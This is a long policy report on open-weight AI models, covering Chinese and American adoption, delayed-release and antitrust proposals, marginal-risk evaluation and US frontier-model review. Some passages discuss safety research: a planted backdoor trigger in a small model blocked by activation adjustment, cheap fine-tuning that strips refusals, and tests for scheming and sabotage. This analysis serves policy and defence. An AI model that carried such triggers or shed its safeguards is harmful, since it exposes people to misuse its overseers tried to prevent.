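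Downloads are a rough measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so automated software tests inflate the totals, especially for small models. A company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers with it adds only one download. Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from their data up to 10 July 2025 but not from later data. The Chinese lead began within weeks of that change, so its exact start date and the speed of growth afterwards are uncertain. The ranking is more certain, because the counts of modified versions and the OpenRouter figures support it. Lambert and Brand both belong to the ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models and can use a Chinese lead to support its case.

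American companies were still far ahead in finished products. Luong cites a RAND Corporation estimate that in August 2025, American models received 93 percent of worldwide visits to the websites of leading American and Chinese models. That December, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek had 451 million. These counts leave out products that run on Qwen without displaying its name. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen for customer service. None of these figures shows that downloading a model led a government to change its policy or a buyer to choose Chinese chips.

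### Whether wide use improves the models

Luong, writing for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that wide use gives China influence and also improves Chinese models through two feedback loops.

Wide use of open models creates two feedback loops. In the first, free models attract software developers, who adapt them and publish the results. Chinese laboratories build on these results and on each other's models, and the better models attract more developers. In the second, cheap open models make it easier for businesses that run factories, warehouses and robots to use AI. Their work produces data that nobody could collect from the internet, and developers use the data to train better industrial models. An inspection camera needs only a small model, so American limits on advanced chips do little to slow the second loop.

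Luong documents the beginning of the first loop well. Developers published more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen. ByteDance turned one Qwen model into a video-captioning model that was the most downloaded on Hugging Face in late 2025, and DeepSeek used another as the base for one of its smaller R1 models. These examples show that companies build on each other's work, but the loop also requires the outside work to improve the next Qwen, and Luong doesn't show that it did. Alibaba could have made the same progress with better researchers, more chips or distillation.

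Lambert and Brand's figures allow a rough test of whether wide use reliably leads to better models. If it did, early leaders should have stayed ahead, but Mistral and Meta both lost their leads. Mistral's models were the basis for 57 percent of new modified versions in December 2023, and Meta's for 44 percent in August 2024. By February 2026, Meta had 11 percent and all of Europe, including Mistral, had 4 percent. Two cases can't rule out a smaller effect, and Chinese laboratories may learn more from one another than Mistral and Meta learned from their users.

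The evidence for the second loop is thinner. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved about $140,000 a year. This shows that AI helped the factory, but to complete the loop, the factory's data would have to reach a developer and improve a model that other factories use. Two Chinese robot makers, AgiBot and Fourier, have taken a step in that direction by publishing training data, but Luong doesn't measure whether models improved as a result.

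Open models can even work against this loop, because a factory that runs one on its own machines can keep its data private. That privacy is one of the main reasons to choose an open model. Luong also reports that Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data, and that a co-founder of Z.ai described the country's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered". Much of the paper is about what "could" happen, and the evidence makes the second loop plausible but does not show it at work.

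### Which benefits need domestic models

American companies can compete to host a Chinese model just as they can an American one, and a hospital that runs a model on its own machines keeps its records just as private with either. Hugging Face, an American company, used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in it had suffered.

| Benefit | Open models that can provide it |
|---|---|
| Lower prices | Any that domestic companies may legally host |
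| Private data and a copy that keeps working | Any |
| Research on a model's inner workings | Any |
| Research on the effects of training data | Fully open models from any country |
| Help for cyber defenders | Any that the defender's own rules allow |
| Sensitive government work | Domestic models, or those of a trusted ally |
| New models if China stops publishing | Domestic models, or those of another country |
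| Influence abroad for the United States | American models |

Sensitive government work is the clearest reason to want domestic models. Agencies may be unwilling to use Chinese models at any price, and two House committees recommended in November 2026 that federal contractors avoid them too. Models from Mistral, a French company, could meet some of this need.

Domestic models also protect American users against losing the Chinese supply. If Chinese companies had stopped publishing on 3 December and the US government had banned their existing models, American users would have had to fall back on Amazon's Ergo. They would have lost about three months of progress but kept most of the savings and all of the privacy. The loss would grow only if American companies then released open models more slowly than Chinese companies would have.

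American models can bring influence abroad only if foreigners want to use them, and there are signs that they do. Lambert and Brand compared each new model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. Six months after its release, the larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models had 20 times as many downloads as its comparison model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 19 times as many after two weeks, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below its comparison model. The comparison was easier for the two American models, because few popular models are their size. Even so, low demand doesn't seem to be what holds American open models back. Meta had supplied the most popular ones, and its share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from 37 percent to zero in the seven months to August 2025, as developers moved to better Chinese models.

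## Releasing older frontier models after a delay

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 less than three months after Claude Fable 5. Under a delayed-release rule, a company would keep a model like Fable 5 closed and earn money from it while it was new, then publish the weights. American users would get American-made open models on a schedule, which no company now promises. Taxpayers would not have to fund the training because the company would already have paid for it.

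### The patent bargain

Patents involve a similar exchange. An inventor discloses how an invention works, and in return the state forbids others to use it without permission. In the United States, this protection usually lasts 20 years from the filing date, after which anyone may use the invention.

The economist William Nordhaus worked out how long a patent should last in *Invention, Growth, and Welfare* (1969). A longer patent gives inventors more reason to invest, but it also keeps prices high for longer. At the best length, the extra invention gained from a little more protection is worth exactly what the public loses by waiting. For an invention that makes a product cheaper to produce, his result is

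1 − e^(−rT) = (1 + ηB) / (1 + ηB(1 + (1 − α)/(2α)))

If the interest rate is 10 percent, a 1 percent fall in price raises sales by 1 percent, and a 1 percent rise in research spending makes the invention's cost reduction 0.1 percent larger, then the best patent lasts about 12 years for an invention that cuts costs by 10 percent. It lasts about 5 years for one that cuts them by 50 percent. The larger invention gets a shorter patent because the public loses more from each extra year of high prices.

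Nordhaus assumed that an invention stays useful indefinitely, but a frontier AI model loses most of its advantage within about a year, so any sensible delay has to be measured in months. A patent also stops everyone else from using the invention, whereas a closed developer relies on secrecy and can't legally stop a rival from training an equally good model. Since the state isn't granting the developer any exclusivity, it has to offer something else in return for the weights, or compel their release.

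### Weights in exchange for an antitrust exemption

Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer suggest what to offer in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026. The leading developers have been asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbor, a provision that would protect them from liability when they cooperate against security threats such as Chinese theft and distillation. The three authors would grant it on a condition:

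1. A developer that wants the protection claims it. One that doesn't want it owes nothing.
2. The developer commits to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule.
3. Independent evaluators assess the risks of each model, and the developer publishes only those that pass.
4. Cloud companies and specialist hosts then compete to serve the model, which keeps it cheap.

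Gupta, Fuller and Speer think American open models lose users to Chinese ones largely because American releases are one-off events that nobody can plan around. They also think developers hold back even their older models partly for fear of distillation. Joint action against distillation would protect a developer's newest model, so the developer should be less reluctant to publish an old one. It could also earn the developer a lot of money, since each extra month of lead is worth $0.7–0.9 billion in the earlier worked example for the lead-time formula.

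### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, whatever their justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that an agreement to pause development is a hard case, because companies that jointly hold back a product could be restricting output, a classic antitrust offence.

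Companies can probably share warnings about an attack legally, but an agreement between them to delay a model may be illegal, even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering.

Companies also have less official guidance since the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. A company can still ask either agency about a specific plan, but the answer often takes months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and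 had not discussed how to counter it.

The Just Security article is by advisers on a U.S. Senate bill that would settle much of this, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would let companies exchange information and help one another counter listed risks, including distillation by China, help with building biological weapons, and loss of control over an AI system. They could also agree to delay or limit a model's development or release if they first notified the Justice Department. In a lawsuit, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The department could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

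The bill contains no condition about publishing weights. It might even let closed developers agree not to publish any, if they could prove that their purpose was to keep dangerous abilities from China. The Manhattan Institute's condition would make such an agreement much harder to reconcile with the exemption.

However, the trade works only if developers want the exemption enough to release their older models in return. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. If the agencies issued clear guidance, developers would get part of what they want without releasing any models.

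Guidance would not protect developers from private lawsuits, though, and four consumers have already brought one. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to slow AI development, as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. A suit like this makes an exemption written into law more valuable to developers, which gives the government more bargaining power.

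Congress also has to be willing to grant an exemption. The companies have asked for broader protection to coordinate a slowdown, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. An open-release condition might ease some of this suspicion, because a company that only wanted to shut out competitors would be unlikely to agree to give them free models.

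### Paid access and small copies

Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* suggests that frontier developers sell Western and allied companies the right to train their own models on a closed model's outputs. The developer would verify each buyer, charge by use and audit what the buyer did. It could delay access to its newest models and withhold the most sensitive biological and cyber abilities. Sequoia invests in the kind of startups that would be the buyers under this plan.

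Sequoia points out that the American company Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 to help train its Inkling model, because it could not lawfully have used GPT or Claude in the same way. Paid access would let such companies train on data from an American frontier model, while its developer earned some money and kept the weights secret. But the public would get an open model only if a buyer decided to publish one. Sequoia suggests that if developers refused to sell access, the US government could eventually make it a condition of major federal contracts. That would pressure companies that have no interest in an antitrust exemption.

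Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) of the AI company Martian, in *Position*, would make release compulsory, but only for small models. Within one to three months of releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to publish an "analog" with 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters, trained on the same data and distilled from the larger model. For a model the size of Kimi K3, the analog would have 14 to 140 billion parameters.

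The purpose is safety research. In one experiment cited by Upadhyay and colleagues, researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model of 0.5 billion parameters and found an adjustment to its internal activity that blocked the trigger. When they translated the adjustment for models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100 percent to under 5 percent. The result is encouraging, but the largest model was only six times the size of the smallest, while a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its smaller analog.

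Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, which looks too low. They allow 5,700 chip-hours for the initial training. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and the usual six operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train on about 170 billion tokens of text, while frontier developers train on many trillions. Training the analog on 15 trillion tokens would take about 500,000 chip-hours and cost $6 million at Upadhyay and colleagues' hourly price. Still, a company that spends billions on computing every quarter could easily afford it.

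Analogs have been compared to generic drugs, but publishing the full model after a delay is a closer match. A generic is equivalent to the original drug and arrives after the patent expires, whereas an analog is much weaker than the original model and arrives almost at once.

### Choosing the delay for Claude Fable 5

The length of the delay determines whether the public gains anything and how much the developer loses. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to the newsletter Zero In. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 148 days later, on 4 November, and that model scored higher than Fable 5 on the index that Raschka used. The table shows what would have happened if Anthropic had been obliged to publish Fable 5 after various delays. The losses come from the lead-time formula and its illustrative figures ($5 billion to develop, a margin of $1 billion a month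 and 12 months on sale), not from Anthropic's accounts.

| Delay | Fable 5's weights published | Compared with Kimi K3.1 Pro | Profit lost, if an open rival cuts the margin by 70–90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 June 2026 | 148 days earlier | $3.4–4.4 billion |
| 3 months | 9 September 2026 | 56 days earlier | $1.3–1.7 billion |
| 6 months | 9 December 2026 | 35 days later | None |
| 12 months | 9 June 2027 | 217 days later | None |

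With a three-month delay, the public would have had Fable 5 eight weeks before K3.1 Pro. If the margin dropped by 70 percent, the developer's profit on the model would have fallen from $2.0 billion to $0.7 billion. If it dropped by 90 percent, a profit of $0.6 billion would have become a loss of $1.1 billion. The 90 percent figure may be closer to the truth. Zero In listed Kimi's prices as 70 percent below Claude's, and a developer that cut its price by 70 percent would lose more than 70 percent of its margin because its running costs would stay the same.

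*Open Models, Closed Minds*, from Truth on the Market, replies to Dean Ball's worry about lost investment. It argues that free models do little harm if customers keep paying for frontier models, and that if customers switch, they have decided the frontier isn't worth its price. This is a good answer when a rival chooses to publish a model, but a weaker one when the law makes a company publish its own.

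Under the formula, a release after six months causes no loss, because K3.1 Pro has already cut the margin. In practice there would be some loss, because banks, federal contractors and others that refuse Chinese models would still be paying Anthropic in December and would welcome free American weights. The release would add little capability, even among American models, because Amazon published Ergo a few days before the six-month date and it scored about as high as Fable 5.

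A one-year delay would be too long for the released models to add much capability beyond what open models already offer. Under that rule, OpenAI would publish GPT-5.2 in December 2026, six months after GLM-5.2, the open model that CAISI judged similar to GPT-5.2.

In *An open letter to Dario* (2026), Gold proposes that companies publish the weights of any model on the day they offer it to the public, because he wants to slow the frontier down. The rule probably would do so, since the developer in the example would lose between $1.4 billion and $3.8 billion on the model. But the rule exempts models that companies use internally, so they would have a strong reason to keep their best models to themselves.

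For Fable 5, a delay of four to five months would have worked best, but nobody could have known that in June. Estimates of the lag run from about three to seven months for most recent models, so any fixed delay will be too short for some models and too long for others. Congress could instead tie each release to an event. For example, a developer might have to publish a model within 30 days of an open model matching it on an agreed private test, and after 12 months at the latest. The developer would keep its whole lead over open rivals. The 12-month limit would matter if Chinese companies stopped publishing, because a year-old American model might then be one of the best open models available. But developers would dispute the test results, and users would lose the predictable dates recommended in the Manhattan Institute's proposal.

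### Voluntary releases of older models

Elon Musk's company, then called xAI, has come closest to trying delayed release. It published Grok-1 in March 2024 under the permissive Apache 2 licence (Willison, *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, 2024). In August 2025 it released Grok 2.5, which Musk called its best model of the previous year, and he promised to release Grok 3 about six months later.

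When xAI released Grok 2.5, Chinese models such as Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V3.1 already led the open field, according to Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months*, which also described Grok 2.5's licence as restrictive and non-commercial. TechBriefly reported that Musk confirmed in February 2026 that Grok 3 would be opened up. About a year after the original promise, xAI had still not published it, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion.

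OpenAI approved its gpt-oss models partly because they were behind the closed frontier, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), and it released GPT-5 two days later. Anthropic had published no open-weight models by July 2026, as Masnick pointed out in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). Judging by xAI's record, even a promised release date means little unless someone can enforce it.

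### Objections to compulsory or scheduled release

Published weights reveal a model's size and internal design, and a developer may still be using that design in its newest model. The weights do not reveal the training data or the full training method, so the developer discloses less than an inventor does in a patent. It could reveal even less by building a separate open model from publicly known components, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

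However, that solution makes it easier for a developer to comply in name only, by releasing a weak model or a good one whose licence forbids most commercial use. Requiring the exact model that the company used to sell would be the simplest rule to check, but it would expose the most secrets. If Congress allowed substitutes, it would have to set a minimum score on private tests and a standard licence.

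Release also makes distillation easier. Anyone with the weights can generate unlimited training data, and the developer can't stop them by suspending an account. They can also see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, which teaches another model more than finished text does. The damage depends on how long the developer waits before release. In September 2026, Fable 5 would probably have been a better teacher than any open model. By December, Chinese developers had K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5.

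A more serious problem with the schedule is that a model can still be dangerous when its release date arrives. Dario Amodei wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, but many older frontier models may not qualify. Anthropic protected the public version of Fable 5 with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Anyone who had the weights could run the model without the classifiers, and users can cheaply train away a model's own refusals. The US government was worried enough about Fable to place it under export controls for 18 days.

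Independent evaluation is meant to identify models too dangerous to release, but each model that fails leaves a gap in the release schedule. A developer could then keep its antitrust exemption while releasing nothing for a year. To prevent this, the agreement would need to require a substitute, such as a smaller model or a version without the dangerous knowledge.

Compulsory release could also conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Vagle notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. xAI has made a compelled-speech argument against a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, and xAI appealed, according to Lawfare. Publishing the weights would give away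 far more than the disclosures required by that law.

Property law is a further obstacle. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation for making them public. But it found no taking where a pesticide maker had submitted data knowing the terms, in return for permission to sell its product. A voluntary trade for an antitrust exemption looks safer under that ruling than the analog mandate, which offers developers nothing in return. But developers could refuse a voluntary trade, and if they all did, the public would get no weights.

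## When a model is too dangerous to release openly

A schedule for publishing older frontier models works only if someone can identify the ones that should stay closed. Every developer of a new open model has to make the same judgment, and nobody can reverse a release.

### What publication changes

Once the weights are public, a developer can no longer rely on classifiers, suspend suspicious accounts or withdraw the model. Only the model's trained refusals remain, and users can remove those by fine-tuning, or training the model further on their own examples. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy paper from Thinking Machines, the maker of Inkling, therefore does not count refusals as a lasting safeguard. Even the AI Frontiers essay that argues for opening the frontier accepts that, other things equal, a model is easier to misuse when it is open than when it is closed.

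The developer can't recall copies either, so anyone who wants a dangerous version can keep it after a safer one appears.

A made-up example shows why this should affect the timing of a release. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of being safe, in which case publishing it now is worth $3 billion to the public. If it turns out to be dangerous, publishing it costs the public $20 billion. On average, publishing now is worth

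0.9 × $3 billion − 0.1 × $20 billion = $0.7 billion

Suppose three months of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the benefit by a quarter, to $2.25 billion. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × $2.25 billion, or about $2 billion, so the developer should wait even though publishing at once looks worthwhile. If the tests caught only half of all dangerous models, waiting would still be worth about $1 billion.

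A closed developer could withdraw the same model at the first sign of trouble. If that limited the loss to $2 billion, an immediate release would be worth $2.5 billion, and waiting would no longer be worthwhile.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. An open model that can write a simple phishing email adds almost none, because many others can too. Marginal risk also depends on when the model is released. A model that would have been the first downloadable one with a dangerous ability in April may add little risk in September if another company has released an equally capable open model by then.

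Thinking Machines assessed Inkling and a smaller version this way before releasing them in July 2026. Its staff tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking, and whether they could use that knowledge. Four outside organisations then looked for problems. FAR.AI, for example, tested biological, chemical and cyber abilities, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Finally, the company fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests, to see what an attacker could get out of them. These versions did no better than open models already available, so Thinking Machines concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

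The fine-tuning test is the most informative of these, because it measures the model that attackers would have. The company also asked whether Inkling would make an existing ability easier to use, which a comparison of top scores would not show.

However, repeated comparisons with the latest open model can hide a growing danger. If each of ten releases made attackers 5 percent more successful than the one before, every developer could call its own contribution small, yet the ten releases together would make attackers 63 percent more successful. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024, would show the total increase. Marginal risk is also least reassuring for the models that matter most, because the first open model with a new ability has no open predecessor to compare it with. Thinking Machines accepts that its assessment will have to change as its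 models approach the frontier.

### The evidence on misuse

The evidence that models have dangerous abilities is strongest in cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. Within months, the open model GLM-5.3 showed similar skill. But these results only measure what models can do in tests. The harm depends on who uses the models, how quickly defenders fix the flaws and whether attackers already had the skill.

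The evidence on biology is weaker. Thinking Machines found that even the compliant versions of Inkling gave no new help with biological weapons, but Inkling is not a frontier model. An AI Frontiers essay cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found that it was unclear how AI affects the real-world ability to make pandemic pathogens. The essay also points out that a model's safeguards are just one of several obstacles, since suppliers can control the materials an attacker would need.

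Dario Amodei worries that biology favours the attacker. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he argued that a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He presents this as a possibility to be tested. The industry letter of that month assumed instead that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Neither side offers evidence that would settle the question for biology.

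Developers may be able to keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model without weakening its general ability. Thinking Machines notes that much of biology rests on particular experimental findings, which a model learns from specific documents and can't easily infer without them. In a 2025 study the company cites, O'Brien and colleagues filtered such documents out of the training data. The resulting models did worse on tests of dangerous knowledge and about as well on other tests. Users can't recover the missing knowledge by disabling a model's refusals. Filtering looks less promising for hacking, because finding flaws in code takes much the same skill as writing it.

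### Who should decide

In his statement, Amodei is most concerned that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. Open weights have little to do with this, because the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese company trained in secret for the army. His second concern is misuse and models with serious alignment problems. Open weights can make this danger worse, but he thinks banning American businesses from using them would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

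He therefore asks for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release. He says the testing would have to include China to be effective. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration because a federal agency could block a release from the first day. Fortune (2026) reported that in August he also backed an industry standards body and said that good rules could allow open weights.

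All three measures would help Anthropic commercially. Two would hold back its Chinese competitors, and the third, testing, requires staff that Anthropic can afford. But a ban on open models would have protected it more, and Amodei rejects one. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn is better evidence of self-interest. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and could make it harder to stop a dangerous release. If that is right, Anthropic was asking for lighter rules for itself.

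In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal oversight. The industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as frontier. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The rules could apply to open and closed models from any country, and weaker models would be exempt.

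The exemption protects startups and universities, but it could also miss dangerous open models. Hassabis wants the body to update the threshold as AI improves. Open models usually gain an ability some months after the leading closed models. If the threshold rises with the best models, an open model could match the hacking ability of an earlier closed leader and still be exempt, even though banks and hospitals have become no safer. The threshold should depend on how much harm a model could do given existing defences, and it should rise only when those defences improve.

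David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, thinks such rules would protect the largest companies. He first accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in October 2025 (Pietsch, 2025). In August 2026 he called the standards body a Trojan horse. According to Benzinga (2026), he expects that voluntary tests will become law and that regulators will then hold open and closed models to the same safety standards, despite their technical differences.

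Sacks, a venture capitalist, has interests too. PYMNTS lists SpaceX, which builds models that compete with Claude, among his firm's early investments. But he identifies a real problem. If a test requires the developer to monitor users or withdraw the model on request, every open model fails, however harmless. A fairer test would measure how much harm people could do with the model in the form they receive it. It would still be harder for open models to pass, because a closed developer gets credit for its classifiers, but that reflects a difference in risk and does not by itself prove regulatory capture.

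An essay in AI Frontiers argues that regulators should allow powerful open models by default, even at the frontier, and restrict one only if there is strong evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Otherwise, it says, people would have to rent essential technology from a few companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". It also warns that vague liability rules hurt open developers most, since they can't control what users do.

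The essay's factual premise is out of date. In August 2025 it was reasonable to say that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages, but Mythos Preview appeared eight months later. The essay's principle does not depend on that premise, and is closer to Amodei's position than the public quarrel suggests. It is compatible with requiring outside evaluation before release, with the results shared with government testers. The remaining disagreement is about models whose tests are inconclusive. Under the AI Frontiers approach, the developer could publish after explaining its decision, while Amodei would give a government agency the power to stop it. Because publication is irreversible, Amodei has the better argument when a model's abilities could cause mass casualties. For lesser harms, a permanent veto based on weak evidence could do the public more harm than it prevents.

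### Staged release

Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in steps and let the evidence from each step decide whether to take the next.

1. Defenders get early access through an API, as they did with Mythos Preview, so that they can find and fix weaknesses.
2. Approved defenders can fine-tune the model on the developer's machines. The winners of a US military research agency's AI security contest fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.
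3. Approved safety researchers can examine the model's internal workings.
4. The public gets access that the developer monitors and can revoke.
5. The developer publishes the weights, if the earlier steps suggest that this is safe.

Thinking Machines says these steps need not end in publication, and that it may hold a model back and publish it once defences have improved. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, when Mira Murati, now the head of Thinking Machines, worked there. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) suggests that she may again decide case by case. The plan also suits the company's business, because it already sells hosted fine-tuning, the second step, through its product Tinker.

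The plan could fail in several ways. Monitored access only shows how people behave while they are being monitored, and the worst users may wait until the weights are published. During the third step, someone could leak the files, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model, and end the process early. A competitor could also publish an equally capable model while the first developer is still on the second step. That would lower the marginal risk of publishing the first developer's model, but defenders would lose the time they had left to prepare.

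The least developed part of the process is deciding when to move from one step to the next. Thinking Machines has not yet defined what evidence would justify each step, how to measure whether defenders are ready, or what would make it stop. It plans to publish more detailed criteria. Without them, a developer under commercial pressure could treat almost any result as permission to continue. Written thresholds and an outside evaluator who could object would make the process more credible.

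### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instructs the National Security Agency to use secret tests of models' hacking ability to decide which are "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers can volunteer such a model for government review for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. They then work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the defence of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days for the review, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

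The order also creates a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes. It states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. It doesn't cover biology, because the NSA's threshold depends only on cyber capabilities.

The review soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department put Mythos and Fable under export controls, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and launched it widely after officials approved in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of export controls now makes it hard for a company to refuse. The Center opposes the administration on many issues, but OpenAI's announcement supports the Center's account of the GPT-5.6 launch.

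### The exemption for open models

The order does not mention open weights. The exemption comes from the framework that the White House showed to AI companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks.

Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, wrote that the exemption applied to American companies' open models. SmarterX, relaying a Bloomberg report, said Chinese open models appeared to be exempt too. The government was considering other measures for the Chinese models. In 2025 it had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

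The exemption probably still applied in early December, since no change is publicly known, but only the government and the participating companies can be sure. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told companies at the August meeting that they might extend the review to open models. The White House had not published the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things the public did not know. Three bills in Congress would replace the arrangement with a regulator that could block dangerous models.

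The best argument for the exemption is that open models trail closed ones. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) noted in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models did not yet match the best American ones. The government learns less from studying an ability in an open model if it has already studied that ability in a closed one. Supporters also want to avoid slowing American developers while Chinese ones publish freely. Tech Brew read the exemption as a possible sign that the administration wants more American open models.

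Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) adds that open and closed models have such different lifecycles that using one checkpoint for both would produce paperwork without equal protection. But this difference is a reason to review open models earlier and more carefully. The government can ask the developer of a closed model to change or withdraw it after release, but its last chance to act on an open model is the review before release.

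The exemption also matters only for open models that are good enough at hacking to meet the NSA's threshold, and those are the ones the government most needs to see. Testing them would be practical, since the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. It would delay an American developer's release by at most 30 days. If Amazon had held back Ergo for that long, its lag would have grown from about six months to about seven.

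The case against the exemption is therefore stronger, as long as the threshold depends on dangerous capabilities rather than on whether the model is state of the art. An American review would still do nothing about a Chinese company that declined to take part.

### What six months can buy

Epoch AI estimated that open models lag closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If a closed developer restricts a model because it is too good at hacking, attackers can expect to download something similar about six months later. The restriction delays the danger, and its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

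They have to get access to the restricted model, use it to find flaws, write fixes and persuade everyone to install them. The last step is often the slowest, especially for the rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that the executive order singles out for help. A simple formula gives the share of systems still exposed when the open model arrives:

exposed share = 0.5^((L − d) / h)

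L is the lag in months, d is the number of months until a fix is ready, and h is the time it takes half of the remaining systems to install the fix. The table sets d at two months for illustration.

| Lag (months) | Exposed if half of the remaining systems install the fix each month | Exposed if that takes two months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3% | 18% |
| 6 | 6% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 71% |
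| 2 | 100% | 100% |

In the faster case, each month cut from the lag doubles the share of exposed systems. GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview by only four to five months, which puts the actual lag closer to the middle of the table than the top.

Delays at the start matter as much as a shorter lag. The 30-day government review comes before trusted partners get the model. If it postpones their work by a month, d rises from two to three, and with a six-month lag the exposed share in the faster case rises from 6 to 13 percent. The 90-day review in the May draft would have raised it to 50 percent. These losses depend on followers continuing to make progress during the review. If they can catch up only by studying the released model, the review delays them too, and defenders lose nothing. The government can also reduce the loss by using the clearinghouse during the review to pass on the flaws it finds.

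The formula assumes defenders find all flaws at once, but they will miss some, and some old equipment never receives updates. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, as in GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks, so defenders have to shorten the time between writing a fix and installing it. AI can help them write and install fixes, and they can also use the open model once it is released.

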